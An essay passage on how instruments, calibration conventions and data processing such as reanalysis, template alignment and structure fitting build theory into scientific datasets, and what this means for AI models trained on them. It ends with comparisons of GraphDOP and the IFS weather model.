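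But people tend to buy spectral cameras for the exceptions. Fu and colleagues mention telling blood from red paint, a skin tumour from the tissue around it, and plastic leaves from living ones. A network can often guess a spectrum by recognising the object, but that doesn't help someone measuring the spectrum to identify the object. A sensor can be good on average and still miss the cases that matter most, as with rare collisions at the LHC.

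Lens flaws can recover some of the lost information. A lens bends different wavelengths by different amounts, so the blur in an image depends on the spectrum, and two metamers can leave different patterns across neighbouring pixels. Fu and colleagues found that networks could sometimes use this blur to tell metamers apart. An instrument can therefore record more about the world than its designers intended, as Katz's did with the footsteps on the stairs.

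Cameras record three numbers because of how human eyes work. *Color constancy in real-world settings* explains that the eye reduces a continuous spectrum to the responses of three kinds of cone cell, sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. A camera with three suitable filters can therefore produce a picture that looks right to people. The layout of the sensor also follows human vision. In the most common design, which Bryce Bayer patented in the 1970s while working at Kodak, half of the pixels have green filters, a quarter have red and a quarter have blue. In the patent, Bayer justified taking more samples of brightness than of colour on the grounds that the eye sees finer detail in brightness. A camera designed for an animal with four kinds of cone would probably record different data from the same pepper.

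### Formats made for eyes and ears

A camera designed for human eyes can record things that no human sees. Each heartbeat changes the colour of the skin too slightly for anyone to notice, but software can recover a person's pulse from ordinary video of the face. This is good evidence for the hopeful view that data can take AI beyond human concepts, since the video contains information that most people filming a face never meant to record.

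Video compression often removes the changes that reveal a pulse because, as *Deep Pulse-Signal Magnification for remote Heart Rate Estimation in Compressed Videos* (2024) explains, video formats save space by discarding what the eye can't perceive. The paper describes an experiment in which even mild compression noticeably damaged the signal, and only videos of at least 10 megabits per second kept it reasonably clear. *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs* (2021) reports that the signal-to-noise ratio falls linearly as the compression setting rises.

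Compression did less harm in *Real-time Webcam Heart-Rate and Variability Estimation with Clean Ground Truth for Evaluation* (2020), where the H.265 format reduced video from 26 megabits per second to 0.26 and heart-rate estimates got worse by only about 0.3 beats per minute. This is probably because estimating an average heart rate takes less of the signal than recovering the exact shape of each pulse. A lossless format made the files almost ten times smaller with no loss of accuracy, so anyone who knows in advance that the invisible part of the video matters can keep it, but usually nobody does. According to *Spatial Artifact Coherence Determines Codec Robustness in Patch-Based rPPG* (2026), even researchers who measure pulses from video test their methods almost entirely on uncompressed or nearly lossless recordings, while clinical cameras transmit at 0.085 to 1.5 megabits per second.

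Audio formats such as MP3 work on the same principle, dropping sounds that listeners are unlikely to notice. A model trained on ordinary video or music therefore receives data that human perception has shaped twice, first in the design of the sensor and then in the compression of the file. Each step can lose information about the world, and later steps cannot restore it.

Many scientific instruments don't imitate any human sense. Nobody can feel the charge of one electron, which Millikan measured with oil drops, or count the 9,192,631,770 oscillations of caesium radiation that define a second. Their designers couldn't check these instruments against what people see or hear, so they relied on theories of electricity, fluids and atoms. Removing human perception from measurement can therefore make the data more dependent on human theory.

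### Calibrating a thermometer without a thermometer

A thermometer converts the volume of a fluid into a temperature reading, so calibrating it depends on a law relating the two. Testing that law requires known temperatures, which have to come from a thermometer. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination, in which the theory and the measuring procedure seem to presuppose each other (Tal, 2013, *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*).

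The usual way to start is to mark the fluid's volume in melting ice as V₀ and in boiling water as V₁₀₀, and then divide the distance evenly:

t = 100 × (V − V₀) / (V₁₀₀ − V₀)

Even the boiling point of water takes some work to establish. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, lists the decisions early investigators faced, including what counts as boiling, where to put the thermometer, and what shape and material the vessel should be. Water with little dissolved gas can get hotter than its usual boiling point without bubbling.

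It is harder to justify dividing the scale evenly. Mercury and alcohol thermometers made this way agree at 0 and 100 because their makers set both scales at those points. They disagree in between because the two fluids' rates of expansion change differently with temperature. Suppose the mercury shows 50 when the alcohol shows 44. At most one of the fluids can be expanding in step with temperature, and there is no thermometer with an already verified scale to check them against.

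The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands more evenly. He argued that calling two temperature intervals equal means nothing until people choose a standard fluid. Henri Poincaré made a similar argument about equal lengths of time, and thought that scientists choose their timing methods to make the description of nature simpler.

If Mach was right, a convention affects every number in a temperature dataset, though it need not remove any information. Both fluids rise as they get warmer, at least over the range where people would use them, so anyone who knows how the scales compare can convert readings from one to the other and back. The inequality then becomes an equality. But a law that is a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, which can affect what a model with limited computing power can easily learn. Finzi and colleagues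 describe a parallel in language, where models learn English text better from left to right than in reverse, although both orders contain the same total information.

Tal objects that conventionalism makes the choice of a standard look more arbitrary than it was. Mid-nineteenth-century scientists based the temperature scale on the expansion of air after detailed experiments on how reproducible the results were with different fluids. The scientists didn't get to decide that some thermometers agree with each other better than others do, and the experiments could show this even though they couldn't show that air expands evenly with "true" temperature.

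The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang based an account of progress, which he calls epistemic iteration, on cases like this. People began by judging hot and cold by touch. They noticed that fluids swell when things feel hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is warmer than another but give no number. People trusted the thermoscope because it mostly agreed with touch, and then used it to correct touch. Isaac gives the example of caves, which feel colder in summer than in winter but are actually warmer. Numbered thermometers improved on thermoscopes in the same way. They allowed better tests of theory, and the improved theory led to better thermometers. In Chang's view, people at each stage need the previous one as a starting point but don't have to accept everything in it.

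The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin suggested the remedy mentioned earlier, checking a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer. This works well for testing one hypothesis, but it doesn't solve the whole coordination problem, because the gas thermometer relies on its own law linking pressure to temperature.

Theory can also be more reliable than measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Thomas Kuhn, in which some of the best measurements of the time contradicted John Dalton's law that elements combine by weight in whole-number proportions. Chemists assumed that the law was right and improved their techniques until the measurements fitted it. A model trained on the older measurements would have had data that was less influenced by Dalton's theory but also less accurate.

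Thalos (2023) argues in *The Logic of Measurement* that these histories prove less than people suppose. The accuracy of a particular reading may depend on theory, but whether a quantity can be measured at all is a separate question. We can establish that length is measurable without a theory of matter, because we can put rods in order and lay them end to end, and these operations behave like comparing and adding numbers.

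The argument is convincing for length. Temperature is harder, since putting two warm bodies together doesn't add their temperatures. A method called conjoint measurement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, partly solves this problem. An experimenter varies the temperature and pressure of a gas and records only which combinations give a larger volume. If the resulting order meets certain conditions, it is enough to construct numerical scales for both temperature and pressure. Someone still has to think of varying those two quantities, so the method depends on human framing even if no theory of heat enters the scale.

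### Why different instruments agree

The American philosopher Ronald Giere held that each instrument, like human colour vision, responds only to limited aspects of the world, so scientists always know the world from some perspective. He called this position perspectivism. The photograph and the spectrum of the red pepper are both correct but incomplete.

Two instruments together can reveal a fact that neither reveals alone. Tulsiani describes two independent random bits and a third bit that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Knowing just one of the first two bits doesn't help us predict the third, but knowing both determines it. If the first two bits are readings from different instruments and the third is a fact about the world, a model trained on both readings could learn that fact. This is probably the best reason to train one model on many kinds of scientific data, as Ho and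 Wang want to do. Such a model could learn more than it would from any one instrument, but it would still be limited to what all the instruments together respond to.

Realists about measurement think instruments that depend on different theories so often give the same answer because they are responding to the same facts. Isaac defends a version of this view with the Avogadro constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin measured it in the early twentieth century from Brownian motion, the jiggling of small grains in a fluid. Millikan calculated it by dividing the charge of a mole of electrons by the charge of one electron. With modern values, that is 96,485 coulombs divided by 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, or about 6.02 × 10²³. In Millikan's experiment, the Brownian motion that Perrin used as evidence was only a source of noise. Other physicists obtained similar values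 from the radiation of hot bodies and from the blue of the sky.

The agreement also became much tighter, going from Millikan's four significant figures by 1911 to at least nine by 2014. Isaac argues that redefining terms can't produce this tightening. Biologists can decide to count birds as dinosaurs, but physicists can't decide that 6.1 is close to 6.9, because the distances between numbers were settled before anyone measured anything. More careful work wouldn't bring the results together if nature weren't stable at the point where physicists measure it.

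Isaac concludes that successful measurements reveal fixed points in the world, such as the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen, and the distances between them, but don't prove the theory that scientists use to describe those points. All the methods for measuring the Avogadro constant relied on the assumption that matter consists of particles, so their agreement supports the measured value more strongly than it supports the existence of particles.

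Opponents reply that agreement may show only that people have adjusted the instruments to match each other. Their favourite example is world time, a weighted average of many atomic clocks in which the clocks that have agreed best with past averages count for more. Chang goes further and says that truth, as correspondence to reality, is unattainable. The clocks do show that shared methods can produce agreement, and instruments can also share a bias that no comparison between them will detect. But mutual adjustment is a less plausible explanation for the agreement between measurements of the Avogadro constant, because the methods had so little in common.

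Isaac's position implies that when independent methods converge on the values in a model's training data, we have good reason to think the world determined those values, whatever theories went into the instruments. But people still chose to describe the world in terms of temperature, charge or moles, and convergence doesn't show that this was the only good choice.

### The kilogram since 2019

Until 2019, a kilogram was the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris. Since then, scientists have defined it by giving the Planck constant, a basic constant of quantum physics, the exact value 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹. Seconds and metres have their own definitions, so fixing this number fixes the kilogram. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes applying the definition in practice as "a highly theory-laden task". One method balances a weight against an electromagnetic force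 and uses quantum physics to relate the electrical readings to the Planck constant. Another counts the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon.

The same revision gave the Avogadro constant an exact value, so a number that physicists had spent a century measuring is now fixed by convention. Mach would have recognised the convention, but physicists adopted it only after their measurements had slowly converged, leaving very little room for choice. Experiments can still expose errors in the theory. If the quantum physics behind the electrical method were wrong, that method and the silicon sphere would probably give different values for the kilogram.

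Metrologists also chose the new value so that existing weights would stay the same within the uncertainty of their measurements. A model trained on decades of ordinary weighings would detect no break in 2019, although the unit now depended on quantum theory instead of a piece of metal.

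## How readings are turned into datasets

A rain gauge at a weather station holds 35 millimetres of water, and an observer writes "35" in the log. Wind can blow drops past the gauge's opening, so more rain may have fallen than the gauge caught. Bokulich and Parker (2021) explain in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* that a meteorologist who wants to measure rainfall can treat the wind as interference and, if she knows its speed, correct the reading with an equation for wind loss. Another meteorologist who wants to measure the wind can treat the rainfall as interference and, if she already knows how much rain fell, use the same equation and reading to estimate the wind speed.

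Data are model-laden if people used a theoretical or statistical model to convert, correct, fill in or generate the values. Most published scientific data are model-laden in at least one of these ways. Data called "raw" can be too, because researchers often use the word for whatever their own study starts from, even if someone else has already processed it heavily. So anyone who trains AI on measurements needs to know how much each value still depends on the world after processing.

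### Seven kinds of model-laden data

Bokulich, in *Towards a Taxonomy of the Model-Ladenness of Data*, distinguishes seven kinds, with examples from the earth sciences.

| Kind | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Turn the quantity an instrument responds to into the one they want | Geophysicists time an echo from buried rock and calculate the depth from an estimated speed of sound. |
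| Correction | Subtract influences they don't want | Surveyors remove the effects of latitude, height and nearby hills from gravity readings. |
| Interpolation | Fill gaps between measured points | Prospectors estimate the magnetic field between scattered survey points to map ore deposits. |
| Scaling | Carry values from one size or duration to another | Hydrologists use small cores of sediment to estimate how water moves through a whole aquifer. |
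| Fusion | Combine different kinds of record | Geologists merge fossils, volcanic ash and magnetic reversals from many sites into one timeline. |
| Assimilation | Blend observations with the estimates of a running model | Volcanologists combine measurements of ground movement with a model of the magma below. |
| Synthetic data | Generate values with a simulation | Palaeontologists simulate a history of life, delete parts of it as fossilisation would, and test whether their methods recover the rest. |

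Converting readings can be harmless if the dataset keeps the model used to convert them. A seismic echo that takes t seconds to go down and back at speed v comes from a depth of vt/2, so two seconds at 3 kilometres per second means a depth of 3 kilometres. If the speed is really 3.3 kilometres per second, the depth is 3.3 kilometres. The time is measured, but the speed comes from a model of the layers underground, which geophysicists build from a few boreholes and extend sideways. Anyone with both the depths and the speed model can recover the original times, but someone with only the depths can't tell an error in the speed model from a real dip in the rock.

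Corrections can be much larger than the signal. Geologists who measure gravity are looking for slight variations due to the density of the rock, but differences in latitude alone can change a reading by up to 5,000 milligals, and hills in mountainous regions can change it by tens of milligals. Bokulich says the readings are useless to geologists until someone has subtracted these other effects. Anything the corrections don't account for stays in the data, including effects nobody expected.

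Interpolation usually assumes that nearby places are alike, so the map won't show a small ore body that lies between two survey points and doesn't affect the reading at either. Fusion, which combines different kinds of data, requires rules about which evidence can be adjusted when sources conflict. One program for building geological timelines keeps dated ash layers fixed but lets the period in which a species lived extend beyond its known fossils, because the oldest known fossil is unlikely to be from the first members of the species.

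Synthetic data differ from the other six kinds because no instrument interacted with the thing they describe. Bokulich includes them because researchers use them to test the other methods. If a correction fails on simulated fossils whose true history is known, it probably won't work on real ones.

### Blending a forecast with an observation

Assimilation mixes theory and measurement most thoroughly, and a single temperature is enough to show how. Suppose a weather model forecasts 280 K and a thermometer reads 282 K. The forecast has an error variance of 1 and the observation a variance of 4, which means that their typical errors are 1 K and 2 K. The standard method chooses the temperature x that makes this sum as small as possible:

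J(x) = (x − 280)² / (2 × 1) + (282 − x)² / (2 × 4)

The first term is a penalty for moving away from the forecast, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the observation. A larger variance makes a penalty weaker. At the minimum, x − 280 = (282 − x)/4, which gives x = 280.4. The observation's weight is the forecast variance divided by the total:

1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and 280 + 0.2 × 2 = 280.4

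So the model supplies four-fifths of the published value. This weighting makes sense because, if the two errors are independent and average out to zero, the blend has an error variance of 0.8, which is lower than the forecast's and much lower than the thermometer's.

The benefit depends on people estimating the errors correctly. If the forecast's variance were really 4, the two sources should get equal weight and the best estimate would be 281 K. If the forecast were always 1 K too cold, the blend would be 0.8 K too cold on average, and averaging over more days would not remove that bias.

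But the forecast also reflects data, because it started from an earlier blend that included observations. Suppose the model just carried each temperature forward unchanged and every new observation got a weight of 0.2. After ten rounds, the original forecast would contribute 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the value, and the ten observations would contribute the rest. A real weather model also calculates how the air changes between observations, and most of the physics enters through that calculation.

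### The ERA5 reanalysis

A reanalysis applies this method to the whole atmosphere over decades, blending observations with a physics-based forecast model to produce a complete reconstruction of past weather. The best-known one, which many AI forecasting models are trained on, is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes how it is made.

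The system works through the past in 12-hour windows. It starts each window with a short forecast from the previous one and calculates what every instrument should have recorded if that forecast were right. For a satellite, it calculates the radiation that would reach the satellite from the forecast atmosphere. The system then adjusts its estimate of the atmosphere at the start of the window to bring the calculated readings closer to the real ones. It does this by minimising a sum like J(x), but for the whole atmosphere at once and with a third term for changes in the instruments' estimated biases. The error estimates also link neighbouring places and different quantities, so a wind observation can change the estimated temperature nearby.

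The result is an hourly record with no gaps, on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart and 137 levels of altitude. Observations influence some parts of this grid much more than others. Hersbach and colleagues describe the mesosphere, high above the weather, as free of observations, so the values there come essentially from the model. A temperature field alone does not show which values are well observed and which come from the model, although ERA5 publishes separate estimates of uncertainty.

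The forecast also affects which observations are used. Staff keep a blacklist of data they know to be poor, such as readings from pressure sensors that have stuck. The system also compares each observation with the forecast and can reject it if the difference is much larger than expected. Most such observations are probably faulty. But the same rule could reject a correct reading of something the model can't represent, which is the kind of reading that someone hoping to go beyond current theory would most want to keep.

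Processing can also add events to the data that never happened. In ERA5, temperatures in the stratosphere and upper troposphere jump on 1 January 2000 because Hersbach and colleagues used different long-term estimates of forecast error before and after that date. They later released another version of the following years, made with the pre-2000 estimate. A network trained on the original version could learn to predict the jump, even though it came from how ERA5 was produced.

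### Fitting atoms to a blurred map

Structural biologists make a similar compromise when they work out the shape of a protein. In X-ray crystallography, they send X-rays through a crystal of the protein and record the brightness of the spots that the scattered rays form on a detector. The detector can't record the phases of the scattered waves, so researchers estimate them, often using a similar protein whose structure they already know. A computer then uses the brightness and the phases to calculate a map of where the electrons are concentrated. Researchers fit a chain of atoms into this map, or into a comparable one made with an electron microscope.

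Many maps are too blurred to show single atoms. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and a map with a resolution of 3 ångströms merges them into one blob. Fitting programs therefore minimise another sum of two penalties:

total = w × (misfit to the measurements) + (departure from standard geometry)

The standard geometry is a list of bond lengths and angles that chemists measured mainly in crystals of small molecules, and w sets how much the measurements behind the map count relative to this list. When the map is blurred, the route of the chain still comes mostly from those measurements, but exact bond lengths come mostly from the list. Even so, the published file gives every atom's position to a thousandth of an ångström.

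A network trained on such files, as AlphaFold was, will learn that bond lengths are very regular. The small molecules show that they are regular, but the fitting has made them look more regular than they are. Crystallographers guard against overfitting by leaving a few per cent of the spots out of the fit and checking whether the finished structure predicts them. This test will usually catch a wrongly traced chain but might miss a bond that is slightly off.

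### Einstein from noise

The assumptions behind temperatures and bond lengths are visible in the formula, but assumptions can also enter through a step that looks like routine data cleaning. In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers freeze many copies of a molecule and photograph them. The images are extremely noisy, so software aligns them with a template, a rough guess at what the molecule looks like, and averages them to cancel the noise.

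*Einstein from Noise* (2024) analyses what happens if the images contain only noise. Averaging them as they are gives a blank image. But if we first shift each image to where it best matches a photograph of Einstein, the average looks like Einstein.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose each image is a ring of 100 random pixels with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the template is one bright pixel at a marked position. The rotation that best matches an image to the template always moves the image's brightest pixel to the mark. The brightest of 100 such values is about 2.5 on average, so averaging the rotated images turns random pixels into a spot about 2.5 high at the position set by the template, with almost nothing elsewhere.

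Averaging more images makes the false result look more certain, because the spot stays at 2.5 while the noise around it fades. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, prove for a simplified version of the alignment problem that averaging more observations can stabilise the template's imprint without removing it. They also find that when the images contain a weak real signal and the template is sufficiently complex, the signal changes the average only in proportion to the square of its strength, so a signal half as strong has about a quarter of the effect.

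The same bias can arise before any alignment. Researchers first have to find the molecules in the microscope's images, often using software that picks patches resembling a template. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that picking from pure noise in this way also produces structure. According to *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025), this bias played a prominent part in a dispute over the structure of an HIV molecule.

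This complicates the distinction between selection and content. A detector recorded every pixel and nobody altered a value, but the content of the final image came from people, who selected and arranged the pixels using a picture they already had as a template. One simple check is to repeat the process with a different template. If the result changes to match the new template, the image's content came from the template.

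### Walrus and AION-1

Polymathic AI has released two models whose training data differ in this respect. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* describes both Walrus and AION-1 as trained on "real scientific datasets", which is fair for AION-1 but misleading for Walrus.

Walrus, the fluid model, learned from the simulations in the Well, whose 16 datasets cover things such as sound waves, mixing fluids and exploding stars (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, *The Well*, 2024). The basic task in the paper is to predict the next state of a simulation from its current one. A network that did this perfectly would also reproduce any errors in the underlying equations and in the method of solving them. Such a network is useful in practice because it is faster than the simulations, some of which take months on a supercomputer. A member of the team told the University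 of Cambridge that Walrus was a step towards a general-purpose model "for physics-based simulations", which is more accurate than the foundation's phrase.

One of the 16 datasets simulates a simplified atmosphere whose starting state approximates real weather. That state comes from ERA5, a reanalysis that blends measurements with a forecast. The simulation then applies a second set of equations, so even in this dataset the measurements reach the network only indirectly.

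The Well can still contain surprises. Its simulations of polymer solutions include a chaotic kind of flow that researchers discovered only recently, and a network might notice a pattern in the simulated data that people have missed. But it can't find evidence there that the equation used to generate the data is wrong about the world.

Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained the model AION-1 on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five telescope surveys. They used self-supervision, hiding some of the data on each object for the model to predict. The inputs were already processed, although they write in *AION-1* that such models can draw physical insights from "raw data alone". The images were calibrated, and came with the surveys' estimates of the noise in each pixel and masks over bad pixels. For each galaxy in the largest survey, the inputs also included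 an estimate of how much dust in the Milky Way reddens its light, and a size and shape that software estimated by fitting an idealised model of a galaxy to the image. For objects with spectra, they included a redshift, the stretching of light that astronomers use to work out distances, as calculated by the survey's software.

Some of the values that AION-1 learns to predict are the results of astronomers' models. Parker and colleagues process the data further by converting images, spectra and single numbers into a limited set of codes. They sort each single number, for example, into one of 1,024 bins. They acknowledge that the conversion limits the information the model can capture.

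Still, what was in the sky determined most of the pixels, and AION-1 learned things that nobody had supplied as inputs. Its training data contained no stellar temperatures or chemical compositions. After the team froze the model and trained a small add-on with 5,000 labelled stars, it estimated temperatures with a typical scatter of about 95 K, against 99 K for a specialised model trained on such values. AION-1 could also produce a plausible spectrum of a galaxy from one survey's image, though its training data never paired that survey's images with spectra of that type. All of these results concern quantities that astronomers already use.

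The results for rare objects are weaker. Parker and colleagues gave AION-1 an image of a gravitational lens, a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of another behind it, and asked for the ten most similar images. The largest version scored 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the score of the best earlier model. A search with that score still returns very few lenses.

AION-1 can also generate data, such as a detailed spectrum of a star from a coarse one. In the published example, the main lines closely match the real measurement. Parker and colleagues warn that such spectra may look convincing but be badly calibrated. If someone added them to an archive without labelling them as synthetic, the next model would be trained on them as if they were observations.

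### The case for processed data

Several philosophers argue that processing data can improve it as evidence. Bokulich rejects what she calls the folk view, on which data are pieces of reality and any tampering corrupts them. Gravity readings are a far more accurate guide to the rock after correction, and depths calculated with a good speed model are less uncertain than those calculated without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jim Bogen making a similar point about "impure empirical evidence", which incorporates scientists' judgements and "often tells us more about the world" than pure evidence could.

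In Elisabeth Lloyd's example, data from satellites and weather balloons disagreed with climate models about global warming, and the disagreement was raised at a US Congressional hearing in 2011. Lloyd concluded, in a line Bokulich quotes, that "the models were mostly right and the early data were mostly wrong". ERA5 is also evidence in favour of processing. It fits independent buoy measurements of ocean waves much better than its predecessor did, which suggests that better physics and better blending made the record more accurate.

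Bokulich accepts that processing can add artefacts as well as improve data, and she thinks each method needs to be tested individually. I doubt anyone in this debate would disagree, but this view leaves out something that matters for AI.

To find what theory has missed, AI needs data that can disagree with the theory, but some methods that improve accuracy shrink that disagreement. Subtracting the known effects from a gravity reading leaves an unexplained difference of 2 milligals unchanged. When the weather system blends 280 K with 282 K, however, the published value differs from the model's by only 0.4 K instead of 2 K. This is an improvement if the thermometer was wrong, but if the model was wrong, it removes most of the evidence against the model from the record, unless someone also kept the original observation.

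### Gravitational waves and circular reasoning

On 14 September 2015, the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded a gravitational wave for the first time. It came from two merging black holes. The wave changed the lengths that the detectors measure by about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton, and most of the recorded data was noise. In *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, Doboszewski and Elder (2025) examine whether observations that rely so heavily on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, can also be evidence for it.

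An inference is circular if it uses a result to support an assumption that was essential to producing that result. A measurement can rely on a theory without being circular, as Millikan's oil-drop experiment did. Relying on an assumption becomes a problem when it makes a conflicting result impossible or very unlikely, or when there is no independent way to check the assumption. Einstein from noise is an extreme case of the first problem, because the template appears whatever the noise was.

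LIGO's main searches compare noisy data with templates calculated from general relativity, but two checks together make it very unlikely that LIGO made the same mistake and found a wave that its templates had created. First, other searches without such templates look for bursts of extra power that occur in at least two detectors together, and they also found the 2015 signal. Their result was statistically weaker, because a signal is harder to tell from noise when a search assumes less about it. For two later events, the search without templates found a stronger signal relative to the noise than the main searches did. Second, researchers subtract the best-fitting template from the data and check that the remainder looks like ordinary noise.

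Working out what produced the wave is harder to do without the theory. Researchers calculate

P(θ | d, M) ∝ P(d | θ, M) × P(θ | M)

Here d is the recorded signal, θ stands for properties such as the masses and spins of the black holes, and M is the model, based on general relativity, that predicts a signal from those properties. The left-hand side is the probability of each set of properties given the signal and the model. M appears in every term, so the calculation can compare one pair of masses with another, but can't by itself reveal that M is wrong. If the real signal differs slightly from what general relativity predicts, the model may still fit it well, but with incorrect masses, which would then be published.

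### Five ways to test an assumption

Doboszewski and Elder describe five strategies for finding out whether an assumption determined a result. One is to look for independent evidence. The Event Horizon Telescope team, which used a network of radio telescopes to image the black hole in the galaxy M87, estimated the black hole's mass at 6.5 billion suns using simulations based on general relativity. Astronomers can also estimate that mass from the motions of nearby stars and gas, without those simulations.

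A second strategy is to weaken the conclusion. Researchers vary the assumption, see how much the result changes, and widen the stated uncertainty to cover the differences. The Event Horizon Telescope team did something similar when several methods produced images of M87 that differed in sharpness. It blurred the sharper images to match the least sharp one.

The other strategies bring in rival theories. In the explicit strategy, researchers calculate what a particular rival predicts and compare that with the data, as the telescope team did for wormholes and other exotic objects. In the generic-effect strategy, they look for an effect that a whole class of rivals would produce. For example, if the merging objects had surfaces, which black holes don't, gravitational waves might reflect off them and arrive as echoes after the main signal. Searches for these echoes have so far found none.

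The parameterisation strategy adds adjustable numbers to the predictions of general relativity. When all of them are zero, the predicted signal is the same as in general relativity, and other values represent departures from it. Researchers estimate these numbers from the data along with the masses and spins. The data can therefore provide evidence against the theory even if nobody has worked out a complete alternative.

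Only the last three strategies help with measuring the masses of merging black holes. Each pair merges once and sends out one signal, so there is no independent evidence about it. Widening the uncertainty to cover every possible theory of gravity would leave almost nothing to report. Doboszewski and Elder are still optimistic, because the remaining strategies can expose many kinds of error. They also acknowledge that researchers can usually conclude less when they make fewer assumptions.

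Their optimism seems justified for departures that someone can roughly describe. A departure that no one has imagined is harder to detect, because it may not produce echoes or fit any of the adjustable numbers. The best chance of noticing it is probably in what remains after subtraction, unless the fit has already absorbed it by getting the masses wrong. This matters for the choice of training data. A network trained on a catalogue of black-hole masses would receive values calculated by assuming general relativity, and it couldn't recover the signals from them. A network trained on the detectors' own records would have to handle far more noise, but those records would still contain any departure from the theory strong enough to affect the instruments.

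## Weather models trained with and without a physics model in their data

Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis such as ERA5, which blends observations with a physics-based forecast, but a few groups have trained models on nearly raw observations alone. Both kinds of model describe the same atmosphere, so they offer the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of data with and without a theory mixed in. However, the systems also differ in size, resolution and the instruments they use.

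### What models inherit from a reanalysis

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces the ERA5 reanalysis and also runs a research project on forecasting without it. McNally, Lessig and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* that many AI forecasting systems have an "implicit, unknown and unquantified dependence" on the physics-based models they are meant to outperform. These systems are trained on a reanalysis and start each forecast from a fresh analysis, which is an estimate of the current weather. Both are produced partly with a physics model.

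Weather models trained on analyses, which combine observations with a physics model's forecasts, can inherit the physics model's biases. ECMWF's physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), runs 0.5 to 1 K too cold on winter nights in large parts of Europe. If too few observations correct an error like this, a network trained on the analysis will learn to reproduce it.

They also lack information that was left out of the reanalysis. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, a talk on the project by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), reports that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations. Much of the rest is probably redundant, but forecasters left some of it out because of limits in their physics models. For decades they rejected most satellite readings affected by cloud because those models simulated cloud too poorly for a comparison with the readings to be useful.

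Reanalysis is attractive as training data because it has no gaps and its fields are physically consistent. By 2025, ECMWF had prepared 250 billion observations for AI training, which took up about 2.5 terabytes, whereas the ERA5 reanalysis takes up more than 6,000. Most of the extra volume comes from the physics model filling in the grid, not from extra measurements.

### How GraphDOP works

GraphDOP is ECMWF's main attempt to do without reanalysis. Alexe, Boucher and colleagues (2024) trained the model on observations from 2004 to 2021. It takes in 12 hours of readings and predicts the readings of the next 12 hours.

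GraphDOP's input includes observations from surface stations, ships, buoys, weather balloons, aircraft and many satellites. Few of the satellite instruments measure a quantity that forecasters want. An infrared sounder, for example, measures the radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, which depends on temperature, humidity and several other factors. A physics-based system uses equations to relate the radiation to temperature, but GraphDOP has to learn the relationship from examples in which a satellite and a thermometer observed the same air.

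The first part of the network, the encoder, turns each reading into a list of numbers and sends it to the nearest of 40,320 points spread over the globe, about 111 kilometres apart. A balloon's wind measurement and a satellite's radiation measurement from the same area are therefore combined in one shared internal state. Each point holds 1,024 numbers, a size chosen by engineers, and training determines what those numbers represent.

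The second part, the processor, moves this state forward in time by exchanging information between neighbouring points. The third, the decoder, takes a place, a time and an instrument, combines the three nearest points, and predicts what the instrument would read. It can do this even where no such instrument exists, which is how GraphDOP produces complete weather maps. For longer forecasts, the predicted readings become the input for the next 12 hours.

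During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the average of

w × (y − ŷ)²

over all the readings in the target window, where y is the actual reading, ŷ is the prediction, and w is a weight that engineers set for each type of measurement. Changing the weights changes what the network learns to do well. In the first version, many of the satellite channels mainly sensed the stratosphere, so the lower atmosphere, where the weather happens, had relatively little influence on training.

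An early result from GraphDOP gives some hope that models can work out physics from data. Its one-day forecast showed a realistic jet stream 12 kilometres above the Pacific, where very few instruments measure the wind. Alexe and colleagues suggest that the network learned how radiation measured by satellites relates to high-altitude wind in well-observed places, then applied that relationship elsewhere.

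### Where GraphDOP beats the physics model

In the first tests, which covered the winter of 2022–23, GraphDOP's one-day forecasts of air temperature two metres above the ground had 15% less error worldwide than the IFS's. At three to five days, GraphDOP was still better in the tropics but worse in the northern hemisphere. After five days, its tropical forecasts were 0.1 K too cold on average, while the IFS's were 0.9 K too warm.

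The 15% overstates the benefit of dropping the physics. GraphDOP had observations about five hours more recent than the IFS did. Alexe and colleagues also note that ordinary statistical corrections, which this comparison left out, can cut the IFS's temperature errors at stations by 10 to 15%. GraphDOP also used two-metre temperature observations that the IFS did not, because ECMWF only began feeding them into its operational forecasts in November 2024.

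The IFS was significantly better than GraphDOP worldwide at predicting the readings of AMSU-A, a microwave instrument that senses temperature at different heights. The exception was one channel sensitive to the lower atmosphere, where GraphDOP's error in the tropics was 25% lower one day ahead and 8% lower five days ahead.

ECMWF has since added observations and changed the model to advance in three-hour steps. *AI-DOP*, a 2026 newsletter article by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, compares the newer version with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022, checking both against observations.

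| Quantity | Region | GraphDOP compared with the IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 metres | Northern hemisphere outside the tropics | Starts with an error of 1.8 K against 2.4 K; the two are level by day 4 |
| Wind at 10 metres | Northern hemisphere outside the tropics | Lower error out to day 10 |
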